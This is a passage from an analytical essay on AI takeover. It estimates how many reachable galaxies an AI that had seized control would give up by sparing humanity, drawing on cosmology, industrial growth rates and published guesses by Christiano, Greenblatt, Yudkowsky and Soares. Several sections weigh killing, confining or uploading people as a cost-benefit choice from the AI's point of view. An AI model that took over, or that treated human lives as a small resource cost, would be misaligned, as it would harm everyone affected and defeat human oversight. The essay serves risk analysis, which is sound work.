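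Holding a steady speed takes thrust, because a coasting ship gradually slows relative to the galaxies it passes as space expands. *Seven Novel Observational Tests of General Relativity* (2022) calculates that a star flung out at a tenth of light speed would cross a comoving distance of 260 million parsecs, or about 850 million light years. A ship that held that speed would go roughly twice as far. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes also coast, so at 50 percent of light speed they reach 4 billion light years instead of 8. For slow coasting ships, waiting a year reduces final reach by closer to one part in six billion (own calculation). This loss is slightly smaller than for ships that hold their speed, because a ship that leaves later starts at full speed on a date when an earlier one would already have slowed.

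Ship speed affects final reach far more than the departure date does. Ord remarks that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft faster by one part in five billion. A third of that increase is enough, because the reachable volume is proportional to the cube of the speed. For a ship at half the speed of light, an extra nine millimetres per second makes up for a year's delay (own calculation). In the launch study, switching from fission to fusion rockets multiplies the number of reachable galaxies by 6.6, so the faster ships could leave roughly ten billion years later and still reach about as many (own calculation).

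As with research on faster factories, an improvement that the AI could have made anyway doesn't count as a benefit of the pause. But an AI that settled for even slightly worse guns or engines to launch a year sooner would lose more galaxies than it saved.

### Starlight that nobody collects

Waiting wastes starlight as well as putting galaxies out of reach, because stars burn whether or not anyone collects their light. Bostrom (2003) made this loss famous in *Astronomical Waste*. He estimated how many simulated human lives advanced computers could support using the stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the region of some 10¹³ stars around the Milky Way. By his estimate, every second of delay in settling it forgoes about 10²⁹ of these lives, or over 10¹³ lives if only biological humans count. He also pointed out that galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay that people can realistically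 influence lasts years or decades. The loss is therefore a small share of the total despite its enormous absolute size, as with the three galaxies a year.

The size of the loss from unused starlight depends on what the agent can use as fuel. The Sun puts out 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year, which by E = mc² is equivalent to 1.3 × 10¹⁷ kilograms, or about one part in 15 trillion of its mass (own calculation). According to Ord, stars turn less than 0.1 percent of their mass into starlight over their lifetimes. A year of sunlight is therefore at least one part in 15 billion of all the light the Sun will ever give. Because the Sun has about five billion years of steady burning left, a year of sunlight is about one part in five billion of the light still to come (own calculations). For an agent that lives on the light of Sun-like stars, the loss from unused starlight is therefore about the same size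 as the loss from galaxies that move out of reach.

An advanced agent would probably not depend on starlight. Matter that spirals into a black hole gives off 5.7 percent of its mass as light before it falls in, and Ord suggests this as a far better way to use a star than letting it shine, though he admits the engineering would be formidable. If it worked, the light the Sun wastes in a year would be about one part in 850 billion of the usable energy, around 150 times less than the yearly loss to cosmic expansion (own calculation). Olson's earlier *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) considers scenarios in which civilisations convert between 1 and 5 percent of all cosmic matter into radiation. All the starlight there will ever be is less than a thousandth of that radiation. Stars make up less than a tenth of ordinary matter, most of which is thin gas. Nobody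 knows how to gather gas from between the galaxies, let alone dark matter, so these scenarios are at the optimistic end of the range.

For distant galaxies, a one-year delay at launch grows by the time of arrival, so the pause is not an exact time shift, as with the launch windows to Mars. The delay grows because light and ships take longer to travel between galaxies as space stretches. A ship that leaves a year late arrives late by one year multiplied by the factor by which space has stretched since launch. For a galaxy in the middle of the arrival schedule, that factor is about five, so the ship arrives about five years late. The delay grows without limit toward the edge of reach, and the late ship never arrives at a galaxy on the very edge (own calculations).

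So each year of pause at home means several years of starlight go unused in the distant galaxies, but those galaxies will be using up their fuel slowly by then. When the ships arrive, tens of billions of years from now, most stars like today's Sun will have burned out. A larger proportion of the remaining stars will be red dwarfs, the smallest of which take trillions of years to use up their fuel. Five years out of a trillion is one part in 200 billion (own calculation).

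## What sparing the Earth would cost an AI

An AI loses about one part in 5.5 billion of the galaxies it could reach for each year of delay, so what it loses by sparing humanity depends on how many years that delays it. Nearly all of the delay would come early, when the AI has just taken over and has only the Earth's mines, power stations and factories. It shares these with eight billion people who need food, water and a tolerable climate. Once most of its industry is in space, leaving the planet alone would hardly slow it.

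### The published guesses

In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that sparing the Earth would delay an AI by closer to a month than a year. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guessed that the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. Christiano warned that the delay is hard to estimate because it depends on how the AI's growth unfolds. It would shrink to hours or days under MIRI's picture of very rapid change, but he finds that picture implausible.

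A month's delay loses one part in 66 billion of the reachable galaxies, and a day's delay about one part in two trillion. Christiano separately guesses that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. A delay of five and a half years would lose a billionth of the galaxies, and a delay of two days would lose a trillionth (own calculations), so his guesses are at least consistent with each other.

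Greenblatt's figure depends on what the AI is trying to save. Preserving the Earth as a habitat would take the most resources, though he still thought it would probably take less than a billionth of what the AI has. The AI could use less by boiling the oceans and destroying the biosphere while people live in shelters. Scanning people's brains and running them as software, which he calls uploading, would take the least. He put that at perhaps a trillionth, or about two days of delay (own calculation). When a commenter questioned the gap between shelters and uploading, he answered that the delays looked comparable after all, since the AI has to round people up either way.

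In the same discussion, he separately estimated that leaving the Earth intact and doing more of the growth in space would take less than three years, and probably less than one. That's much longer than a month, but even a three-year delay would lose only about half a billionth of the reachable galaxies (own calculation).

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that an AI would lose time by sparing the Earth. They point out in *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page of their book's online supplement, that an AI could boil off the oceans to cool its computers and turn the Earth's matter into probes. An AI that did neither would reach the galaxies later, though they don't estimate how much later.

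Sparing the Earth would also take some resources permanently. If the AI surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, it has to leave a gap that follows the Earth around its orbit and aim the collectors' infrared glow away from the planet, which would take some engineering. Greenblatt estimated that giving humans an entire star in the long term would take far less than 10⁻²⁰ of all galactic resources. With 20 billion reachable galaxies of a hundred billion stars each, one star is about 5 × 10⁻²² of the total. A month's delay loses about 0.3 of a galaxy on average, or roughly 30 billion stars (own calculations). Even if the AI gave up the Sun altogether, it would therefore lose far less than it lost while moving people into shelters.

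### How fast an AI's industry could double

A delay of a few doublings could last months or decades, depending on how fast the industry doubles. Economic history offers little guidance on that speed, because no economy has ever been able to manufacture its own workers. Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) notes that most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth.

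Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, gets a much higher figure in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and assumes that robots and computers do all the work and that the economy reinvests everything it makes. He finds that such an economy would double its physical output roughly every year with 2017 production methods. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) also estimates a doubling time of about a year for robot factories that use current physical technology.

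Better methods would shorten the doubling time. An economy on course to double in a year doesn't need machines built to last 30 years, and it doesn't need offices or driver's cabs. Binder estimates a doubling time of four to eight months with such changes and some older production methods that use more labour and less machinery.

Binder then considers energy supply alone, using technology that is plausible but not yet in use at scale. His solar panel is a thin plastic film, similar to the sheeting farmers lay on fields, and it only has to last a year. Including storage, long power lines and the factories that make all the equipment, he estimates that the energy system could double in between about ten days and a month. This limit applies only to energy, and Binder says that robots, vehicles and chips might hold the economy back more. A commenter on the first part of the series thought that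 doubling the output of advanced chips every year might already be difficult with current technology, but that this was unlikely to prevent fast growth.

So the monthly doubling time used in the examples here is close to the fast end of what Binder considers physically possible for energy. Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss a case for doubling every week in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*.

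All of these figures describe an economy already built for rapid growth, unlike today's. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*, robot production now doubles about every three years, and a shortage of one type of precision gear limits production of humanoid robots to roughly 500,000 a year. Binder expects electricity generation to take four years to double once full automation becomes possible, and two years to double again. An AI that seized the world tomorrow would therefore grow slowly at first, whether or not it spared anyone.

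### Pollution, land and living things

Restraint would slow the AI in several ways, and limiting pollution would probably matter first. Christiano thought the byproducts of rapid industrialisation were a much more important danger to people than an AI that blocks out the Sun. Binder estimates that an economy with today's production costs that burned no fossil fuels would double in closer to two years than one. Humanity's present energy supply, about 2 × 10¹³ watts, would have to double six times to reach the heat limit worked out below. If each doubling took an extra year, the AI would be delayed by six years and lose slightly more than a billionth of the reachable galaxies (own calculation).

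That is longer than Greenblatt's three years, but it assumes that an AI able to take over the world would keep building solar farms the way people did in 2017. Binder expects new technology to make this assumption obsolete within a few doublings. His plastic panels use no fossil fuel for power and double much faster than the fossil-fuelled economy, so an AI that had them would lose little by keeping the air clean.

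Available land limits how much a solar-powered industry can grow. If Binder's panels covered every continent, they would supply about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, over 300 times what humanity uses. An AI that took only a tenth of the land would get a tenth of the power, which is 3.3 doublings short of full coverage (own calculation). It would have to make up those doublings on the oceans or in space.

Burning the biosphere's plants and animals would add little energy, even on Soares's figure of ten days' worth of sunlight. Even if the AI could use all of that energy, solar panels on the same ground would supply as much in 50 days if they captured only a fifth of the sunlight (own calculation). An AI with few panels might still want the fuel, but it would also have coal and gas.

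### A worked example with waste heat

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) treats growing computation as a growing heat source on a planet that can take little more. Sunlight collected on the ground adds little heat, since it would have warmed the ground anyway, but energy from nuclear reactors or from collectors in orbit adds to what the planet has to radiate away.

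Suppose the AI limits the heat it adds to 1 percent of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts per square metre, averaged over its whole surface, or 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts in total, so the AI could add 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts. In the long run this would warm the planet by a little under two degrees, assuming that doubling carbon dioxide causes three degrees of warming (own calculation). People would suffer but could live with it, and the AI could offset some of the warming by reflecting sunlight into space.

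A second AI doesn't care and lets its industry grow until the surface reaches the boiling point of water. A surface at 373 kelvin radiates

5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 373⁴ ≈ 1,100 watts per square metre.

Sunlight provides 240 of those watts, so the careless AI's machines can add about 860, while the careful AI's can add only 2.4. The careless AI can therefore run about 360 times as much industry on the Earth, a difference of 8.5 doublings (own calculation). This overstates its advantage because it ignores the greenhouse effect. With so much water vapour in the air, the planet would reach boiling point at a much lower output.

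Neither AI can reach its final size on the Earth. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that solar power on the Earth could raise the economy's energy capture about 3,000 times, and that collectors elsewhere in the solar system could raise it a billion times more. That is about 12 doublings on the Earth and 30 in space (own calculation). Both AIs have to move, and the careful one moves 8.5 doublings sooner, with a smaller industry. It then has to do in space what the careless one does on the ground:

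delay = 8.5 × (doubling time in space − doubling time on the Earth).

If industry doubles as fast in space as on the Earth, and both AIs move the same fraction of their industry when they leave, the delay is zero. The careful AI starts with less industry in space, but it leaves earlier, and the extra time to grow there exactly makes up the difference.

But growth may be slower on the Moon and Mercury, as one commenter on Greenblatt's notes feared. The table shows how much this matters if the doubling time on Earth is a month (own calculations).

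| Doubling time in space | Delay | Loss of reachable galaxies, parts per billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | none | 0 |
| 2 months | 8.5 months | 0.13 |
| 3.4 months | 1.7 years | 0.31 |
| 6 months | 3.5 years | 0.64 |
| 12 months | 7.8 years | 1.4 |

The third row comes from Binder's simple model of construction lags. If an industry would grow at rate k without any lag, and everything it builds takes a time τ to come into use, it grows at the rate g that satisfies

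g = k × e^(−gτ).

If an industry would double every month without a lag, but every new machine in space spends six months in transit before it starts work, the doubling time rises to 3.4 months rather than seven, because the machines already in place keep producing meanwhile. This assumption is pessimistic, since most machines would be built near where they are used. The resulting delay is still within Greenblatt's limit of three years.

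In the last row, everything in space takes 12 times as long. The careful AI is then almost eight years late and loses a little over a billionth, so Greenblatt's "less than one billionth" is slightly too low. His estimate holds only if industry in space is at most about eight times slower than on the Earth (own calculation). Nobody has built a factory on the Moon, so this is a guess about engineering that we can't check with cosmology.

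The careless AI might also use the oceans as coolant, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. Heating and evaporating them would absorb roughly 3.7 × 10²⁷ joules. An industry that doubles monthly could grow to about 10²¹ watts before the water ran out, some 20 doublings above the careful AI's limit, if it could find that much power. With yearly doubling in space, the careful AI would be 18 years late and lose about three billionths (own calculations). Boiling the oceans lets the Earth hold more than 2,000 times as much industry but only about doubles the delay.

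### The objection about early shares

Sparing humans seems to require the greatest sacrifice from an AI right after the takeover, when they use a large share of everything it controls. This share falls as the AI's industry grows. Because growth compounds, giving up resources early also seems much worse for the AI than giving them up later.

It's true that the share is largest at the start. The final loss is small anyway, because an early expense, like a pause, sets the AI back by some number of doublings, and it still reaches the same ceiling. Suppose the AI starts with an industry of size R₀ and has to spend a fixed part of it, H, on people for ever. Only the rest can build new industry, so

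dR/dt = g(R − H), which gives R(t) = H + (R₀ − H)e^(gt).

The first H soon hardly matters, and the AI grows as if it had started with R₀ − H and had nobody to support. Giving people a fixed amount of output forever therefore causes the same delay as losing the corresponding share of the industry once, at the start. If people take half of the initial output and the same absolute amount from then on, the AI falls behind by one doubling. At monthly doubling, that is a one-month delay, which loses one part in 66 billion of the reachable galaxies. If they take 99 percent of the initial output, the AI falls behind by 6.6 doublings, which loses about one part in ten billion at monthly doubling and slightly over one part in a billion at yearly doubling (own calculations).

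Human bodies need much less than that. Yudkowsky and Soares give 100 watts per person, or 800 gigawatts for eight billion people, which is 4 percent of humanity's present energy supply. Setting that much aside from the start would delay an industry that doubles every month by about two days (own calculation). Growing food takes far more energy than the food contains, so the real requirement would be several times larger, but the delay would be long only if the requirement approached the AI's entire output.

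The size of the AI's loss depends on people receiving a fixed amount. Binder calculates that an automated economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months instead of every 12. If the AI shared half its output through all 44 doublings from humanity's present energy use to the Sun's full output, it would finish 29 years late and lose about five billionths of what it could otherwise have had (own calculation). Sharing that much would do far more than spare people, because it would also make them extremely rich.

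Early on, humans are also the AI's workforce. In the first stage of Forethought's industrial explosion, AIs direct human workers, and physical output could grow tenfold within a few years before robots replace them. Binder also expects factories to employ more people during the early boom. An AI that killed everyone before it had enough robots would have to restart the mines and power stations without human workers, which might delay it more than feeding people would. People lose this protection once the robots are ready, but by then keeping them alive takes a smaller share of the AI's resources.

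### Whether a tiny share is a small price

A billionth of the reachable galaxies is still 20 galaxies. A reader of Greenblatt's notes asked why an AI that liked humans only slightly would give up even one galaxy, and backed the objection with an analogy.

He compared the AI to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05. Although the shopper values an apple a hundredth as much as a peach, he spends his whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than a hundredth of it on apples. Even a shopper who likes variety may buy only his five favourite fruits, and so no apples if they are his tenth favourite. In the same way, an AI could slightly prefer a world with humans and still use every galaxy for something it likes better. The analogy shows that a slight preference needn't earn even a small share of the resources. For that to happen, the AI's other desires must have diminishing returns,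 or its mind must work in some other way that gives minor concerns a share.

Greenblatt replied that he wasn't assuming diminishing returns or a taste for variety. He called the shopper's attitude towards apples a slight preference, rather than a willingness to give up a fixed share of one's resources however rich one is. He conceded that an AI that cares only about the final arrangement of matter wouldn't keep humans alive, since it has no reason to favour whoever was using the matter first. But people often have other kinds of motives. He thought that even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth for one more galaxy, or kill aliens for their resources when leaving them alone required giving up so little.

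Both sides accept the same estimate of the loss and disagree about the unit in which to measure "slight". Let U be the value to the AI of all the galaxies it could reach, N their number and b the value it places on sparing humanity. If every galaxy is worth the same to it, a delay that loses a share x of them is worth paying when

b > xU, or equivalently b > xN × (U/N).

In the first form, the AI must value humanity at more than one part in 66 billion of everything it could ever have to accept a month's delay. In the second, it must value humanity at more than about 0.3 of a galaxy. These are the same condition (own calculation), though only the first sounds easy to meet. Valuing resources linearly therefore rules out sparing humans only if the AI also values them at much less than a single galaxy, as the critic supposes.

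If there were ten times as many galaxies as astronomers think, spread in the same way, a month's delay would still lose one in 66 billion of them. An AI with Greenblatt's kind of caring would still accept the delay, but one that values humanity at half a galaxy would now refuse, because the delay would lose three galaxies (own calculation). Greenblatt thought the first kind of caring didn't depend on questions like "exactly how big is the cosmic endowment".

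Another reader made the comparison for a single person. He assumed that a kilogram of matter could perform at least 10³⁵ operations per second, and allowed each human a hundred times their body weight in supplies. One second of one human life then displaces about 10³⁹ operations, which he estimated would take all the computers now in existence three billion years. On the same assumptions, all eight billion people and their supplies would take up about one part in 100 billion of the Earth's mass (own calculation). Both figures describe the same matter, and we can't tell from them which would influence an AI.

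Whether AIs would care in Greenblatt's way depends on how their motives work. His critic accepted that relative caring describes some human behaviour, and also minds that resemble a parliament, in which each faction may control part of the budget, but thought it a poor fit for a generic agent trained by reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and reward. A third reader argued that human-like insensitivity to scale would damage a superintelligence's other abilities. Greenblatt considers it plausible that an AI's preferences won't be entirely linear. He later estimated a chance of about 35 percent that AIs would care enough, for their own reasons, to spend more than one ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive, though neither he nor his critics had measurements to go on.

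The strongest evidence for relative caring comes from people. Christiano observed that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most societies would spend far more than that on protecting the environment, or even on gods they are fairly sure don't exist. But people have never had to choose between such things and a galaxy. Greenblatt also points out that people and organisations rarely handle extremely small priorities well, because attending to them takes effort. He thinks an AI in the middle of a huge industrial expansion might do better.

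Another difficulty is that an AI may have many small concerns. One commenter imagined an AI that cares about humans and a vast number of other things about equally, so that each gets less than a billionth of its resources. A reply to Yudkowsky's essay imagined a future AI that refuses to give humanity the Earth because 99 earlier generations of AI would then want a planet too. The problem is serious if every claimant wants a separate galaxy, but less so for claimants that already live on the Earth, because they can share one delay. An AI that keeps the planet cool for humans also keeps it cool for whales and forests, so saving more species doesn't lengthen the delay (own argument).

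*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* addresses a simpler case with Yudkowsky's analogy of a billionaire who won't give a stranger $77. Commenters objected that the billionaire, Bernard Arnault, has given large sums to charity, and that humanity would be asking to keep something it already has, not for a gift. One commenter thought Arnault probably would pay $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction. These objections make him a poor model of an AI that cares a little. But Yudkowsky insisted that he meant the analogy only as an answer to people who think AIs will leave the Earth alone merely because the solar system is large. He wrote that Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted to, and that almost everything depends on that condition.

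The analogy is a sound argument against that claim. An AI that doesn't care about humans won't accept even an hour's delay for their sake, however many galaxies it has. Yudkowsky added that an AI that wanted to keep people alive wouldn't need a large solar system to do it, since the 800 gigawatts required is a fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. The size of the universe matters only for an AI between these two, one that would give up a billionth of its future for humanity but not, say, a tenth.

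## When growth never levels off

An AI that pauses for a year catches up only because the AI that never paused eventually stops growing. If growth has no limit, the loss from pausing depends on how it continues.

The table shows how much smaller an agent's resources are after a one-year pause, as a share of what they would have been on the same date without it (own calculations). The first row is the industry from the earlier example, which doubles every month until it uses the Sun's whole output.

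| Growth | After 10 years | After 1,000 years | After 1 million years | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly doubling up to a ceiling | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 | closes |
| Cubic, without end | 27% | 0.3% | 0.0003% | grows without limit |
| Exponential at 2% a year, without end | 2% | 2% | 2% | grows without limit |
| Monthly doubling, without end | 99.98% | 99.98% | 99.98% | grows without limit |

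The last two rows never change because a pause of length d permanently removes a share, 1 − e^(−gd), of what an agent with growth rate g would otherwise have. If the pause lasts a month instead of a year, that share is 0.17 percent at 2 percent annual growth and 50 percent at monthly doubling (own calculation).

The cubic row describes an agent that grows by spreading through space. For about the first 150 years, this agent is missing a larger share than the agent that grows at 2 percent a year, and after that it is missing a smaller share (own calculation).

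In all four rows, the share lost to a short pause is roughly the proportion by which the agent would grow over the same length of time, measured at the date of the comparison rather than the date of the pause. An agent at its ceiling no longer grows, so it has lost nothing. A cubic agent grows by a smaller proportion every year, so the share it has lost keeps shrinking. Even when growth never ends, an early pause therefore causes a large proportional loss only if the growth stays exponential.

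### Comparing infinite totals

If an agent lasts for ever and cares about its output over all time, it also can't compare the paths in the table by subtracting their totals. Every path, including the one with a ceiling, adds up to infinity, and infinity minus infinity has no definite value. Treating all infinite totals as equal doesn't work either, because an income of $2 a year for ever is plainly better than $1 a year for ever, though both add up to infinity.

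The usual remedy is to add up each path only as far as some date T, and then let T get later and later. If one path's running total stays ahead from some date onwards, that path ranks higher. Economists call this the overtaking criterion. (It can't rank two paths that keep taking the lead from each other.)

A pause of length d leaves an agent with a ceiling K short by about K × d, as it does with a fixed end date. Under cubic growth, the shortfall is about 4d/T of the total by time T, so the amount lost grows without limit while its share goes to zero. If the industry doubles every month forever, a one-year pause loses 99.98 percent of the total, however late T is (own calculations).

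The criterion ranks the unpaused path first in every case. But an AI deciding whether to spare humanity has to weigh the shortfall against the value of sparing people. Suppose it sets that value at a fixed amount b, counted once. With a ceiling, it should accept the pause if b is larger than K × d. Without a ceiling, the shortfall eventually exceeds any b, under both cubic and exponential growth. An AI that counts galaxies, like the one Greenblatt's critic had in mind, would then have to refuse even a one-day pause. But an AI that measures the shortfall as a share of the total would still lose almost nothing under cubic growth.

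The answer for growth with a ceiling changes if the AI instead gains b in every year that people survive, and its future is endless. Those gains keep adding up while the shortfall from the pause stays at K × d, so the AI should accept a pause of any length, provided that people cause it no losses afterwards (own argument).

### Deadlines before the ceiling

An agent whose growth has a ceiling can also lose most of its resources to a pause if a deadline comes before it nears that ceiling. Suppose an AI wants as much industry as possible on a particular date and doesn't care what happens later. In the example of 44 doublings, if that date is month 36, a one-year pause does about as much damage as it would if growth never ended. If the date is month 60, the same pause loses only about 6 percent (own calculations).

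A deadline matters this much only if it falls within the few years of doubling. An AI trained to maximise a company's output by the end of the financial year might well have such a deadline, and the size of the affectable universe would then be irrelevant to it.

### The physical case against endless doubling

The economist Robin Hanson argued against endless exponential growth in *Limits To Growth*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. The world economy doubles roughly every 15 years. After 10,000 years at that pace, it would be 10²⁰⁰ times larger. Only about 10⁷⁰ atoms lie within a million light years, so each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living. Much slower growth only postpones the problem. If the economy doubled once a century for a million years, each atom would have to support 10²⁹⁵⁰ people.

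In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky calculates that an economy growing 2 percent a year would be 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size in 8,200 years, which is several of today's world economies for every atom in the galaxy. If it doubled every month, it would reach that size within 20 years. Nobody can cross the galaxy in that time, so the limit would come sooner. With only the 10⁵⁷ atoms of the solar system, the economy would reach one present-day world economy per atom in less than 16 years (own calculation).

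*The future of growth* (Vinding, 2017) collects several similar limits for computing. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram computer working at the limits of physics could perform 10⁵¹ operations per second. Computers that double in power every two years would reach that speed in about 250 years. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman calculated that such doubling can't continue for more than 600 years in any civilisation, even one that expands at the speed of light.

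In *Limits to economic growth*, the physicist Tom Murphy assumes that energy use grows 2.3 percent a year, or tenfold each century. In just over 400 years, humanity would use more power than all the sunlight reaching the Earth provides, and in 1,300 years it would use the Sun's whole output. After another 1,100 years, it would need the output of every star in the Milky Way, although light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

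The light-speed limit is the strongest part of this case, because better technology can't get around it without new physics. In *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) illustrate the limit by treating the galaxy as an investment. They value everything humanity could invest today at $50 quadrillion and suppose that investing it turns the whole Milky Way into plutonium, one of the most expensive materials, over 100,000 years. The annual return is only 0.075 percent. If the galaxy's entire mass instead becomes people who each produce 10¹⁰⁰ dollars a year, the return is still only 0.3 percent. They conclude that long-run economic growth can be polynomial at best, because the matter within reach increases at most with the cube of time. In the table above, the missing share goes to zero in the row for polynomial growth.

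### Value that needs no more matter

Hanson's critics replied that people don't value atoms. On the economics site Econlib (2009), Bryan Caplan said Hanson's pessimism baffled him, because virtual reality could keep raising living standards. In Econlib's *Robin's Atoms* (2009), he answered the atom count by imagining a universe with one person and one very good virtual reality machine, inside which that person is a god. More atoms wouldn't obviously make that person better off. *Staving Off Cosmic Malthus* (2009) suggested that there may be more "room at the bottom", meaning that a given amount of matter might hold more information, or more minds, than Hanson assumed.

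Murphy argues on economic grounds that the economy can't keep growing once physical growth has stopped. Suppose food, energy and materials make up half of the economy, and the other half needs no extra resources to grow. If the economy as a whole still grows tenfold each century, food, energy and materials will make up 5 percent of it after 100 years and 0.5 percent after 200. They would become almost free, although everybody needs them and nobody can produce more. One person could then buy them all and raise the price. Murphy concludes that their price must settle at some finite share of the economy, which stops the rest from growing. This argument is reasonable for markets, but it doesn't apply to an AI that owns everything, because such an AI has nobody to buy from (own argument).

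Karnofsky's answer applies more widely. In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, he supposes that the best second of somebody's life is worth as much as a year of the whole world's output. He then imagines replacing every atom in the galaxy with a person who lives a year made up entirely of such seconds. He calculates that 2 percent growth would reach that much value in 9,150 years. (He counts ten times too many seconds in a year; by my calculation, the correct figure is about 9,000 years.) If growth continued for another 1,200 years, each of those lives would have to be 20 billion times better.

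Karnofsky grants that this is possible in theory. But he thinks a civilisation able to create so much value would have learned how to arrange matter in the best possible way, and would then quickly approach the limit instead of growing by 2 percent a year for thousands of years. If he is right, value also follows an S-shaped curve, and an early pause again loses little value.

Sandberg and Manheim argue that value must be finite even in the broadest sense. A finite region of space with finite mass can be in only a finite number of states, so any ranking of them from worst to best has a finite number of steps. Sandberg and Manheim argue that this remains true when the person ranking the states also cares about how much better one is than another.

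A finite limit can still be extremely high. They estimate that the Milky Way could store at most 10¹³⁴ bits, enough for a number with up to about 3 × 10¹³³ digits. Recording the result of 100,000 years of 2 percent growth takes a number with only about 860 digits. They doubt that storing huge numbers is valuable to anyone, except perhaps a misaligned AI that "wire-heads" by filling the memory that holds its own score with the largest number it can.

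That exception is a problem for the argument about pauses. Each extra bit doubles such an AI's score, so by adding one bit a month it could keep doubling its score for 10¹³⁴ months. Each bit it fails to get halves its highest possible score. If a one-year pause deprived it of one part in 5.5 billion of 10¹³⁴ bits, its final score would be halved about 2 × 10¹²⁴ times (own calculations). A short pause therefore destroys almost all of this AI's potential score, even though it has a ceiling and is perfectly patient, because its score isn't proportional to its resources. The same problem arises in a milder form for any agent that values one enormous mind far more than many small ones with the same total mass.

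Sandberg and Manheim concede that they can't rule out a mistake in present physics, but argue that new theories usually refine old ones and that physicists have tended to find tighter limits over time. One commenter on *The Upper Limit of Value*, a forum post about the paper, still put the chance that we misunderstand the finitude of physics above 0.1 percent.

Even a chance that small could matter a lot. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 0.1 percent chance that its industry can double every month forever. If it pauses for a year, it loses on average about 0.1 percent of its final resources, which is 5.5 million times the loss from cosmic expansion (own calculation). But the commenter's estimate covers every way physics might allow infinities, and most of them wouldn't let an industry keep doubling. If the new physics only gave the AI more space to travel through, the share lost to the pause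 would still shrink toward zero.

### If the standard model of cosmology is wrong

The standard model assumes that dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion of the universe, is constant. Ord asks what would change if it is not. The answer depends on a number called w, the pressure of dark energy divided by its energy density. In the standard model w is exactly −1. In 2021, Ord wrote that measurements put it within about 10 percent of that value.

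If w lies between −1 and −1/3, expansion still accelerates and an agent can still reach only a finite number of galaxies. The argument about pauses therefore still holds, with slightly different figures.

If w is below −1, expansion eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and atoms in an event called the Big Rip. Ord says that a civilisation in such a universe may have to be much less patient. The Big Rip is a fixed deadline, but with w at −1.1 it is about 115 billion years away, long after the doubling has ended, so a one-year pause would lose only a few parts in ten billion (own calculations).

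If w stays above −1/3, there is no event horizon, and ships can keep reaching new galaxies forever. Once matter dominates the expansion, the number of galaxies within reach grows roughly in proportion to time, so the share lost to an early one-year pause falls towards zero instead of stopping at one part in 5.5 billion. The number of galaxies lost keeps increasing, however, so an AI that values the number of galaxies rather than the share would be worse off (own calculations).

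Ord doubts that unlimited reach would mean unlimited resources. Most matter may have decayed by the time ships reach it. The civilisation would also meet others that started elsewhere, and each would probably end up with a finite region.

The best-known evidence for changing dark energy comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a survey that maps millions of galaxies from a telescope in Arizona. In March 2025, the DESI team reported that dark energy that weakens over time fits the observations better than a constant. The preference was between 2.8 and 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which supernova catalogue the team included. Physicists usually want five before claiming a discovery.

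The team's fitted formula lets w change linearly as space expands. If that trend continued, w would rise above −1/3, dark energy would fade, and the event horizon would disappear. But the formula summarizes past expansion, and we can't tell from the data what dark energy will do over the next ten billion years. An AI that took the result seriously should treat the horizon as likely but not certain. If it measures its losses as shares, that uncertainty is no reason to hurry.

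Ord also mentions that dark energy would dwarf every other resource if someone found a way to use it. Its density stays constant as space expands, so the total keeps growing. On the standard cosmological model, a region's volume eventually doubles every four billion years, so this growth would be exponential and endless. But its pace would depend on the expansion of the universe and not on what the AI had built, so a one-year pause would not put the AI a year behind. The AI would have about one part in 5.5 billion less dark energy, because it would hold that much less space (own calculation).

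### Waiting for a colder universe

Some agents might get more from their resources by leaving them unused for a very long time. Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed in 2017 that advanced civilisations may be lying dormant until the universe is colder, which would explain why nobody has seen them. They start from Landauer's principle that the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to the temperature.

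The cosmic background radiation is now at 2.7 kelvin and cools as space expands. Ord calculates that in 500 billion years it will be about a trillion times colder, so the same energy could power a trillion times as much computation. After about 1.4 trillion years, the temperature stops falling at 10⁻³⁰ kelvin because of faint radiation from the event horizon, and waiting longer gains nothing. The civilisation would also have to compute very slowly, because each erased bit warms the machine. Ord treats these figures as upper limits, since it may be impossible to build hardware that works reliably at such temperatures.

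In a 2019 comment on the proposal, Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel argued that it wrongly assumes a computer can get rid of its waste entropy (roughly, disorder) only by releasing heat into the background radiation. Today's universe is full of matter that is far from its maximum entropy and can absorb the disorder instead, one bit for each bit erased. A civilisation can use this matter at any time, and a colder background doesn't improve the rate. If they are right, waiting for the universe to cool has no special advantage.

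An early pause makes little difference on either view. If an AI will wait a trillion years to start its main computation anyway, it loses only the galaxies that move out of reach during the pause. If Bennett, Hanson and Riedel are right, the AI can start at any time, but its matter lasts so long that a year's delay uses up very little of it.

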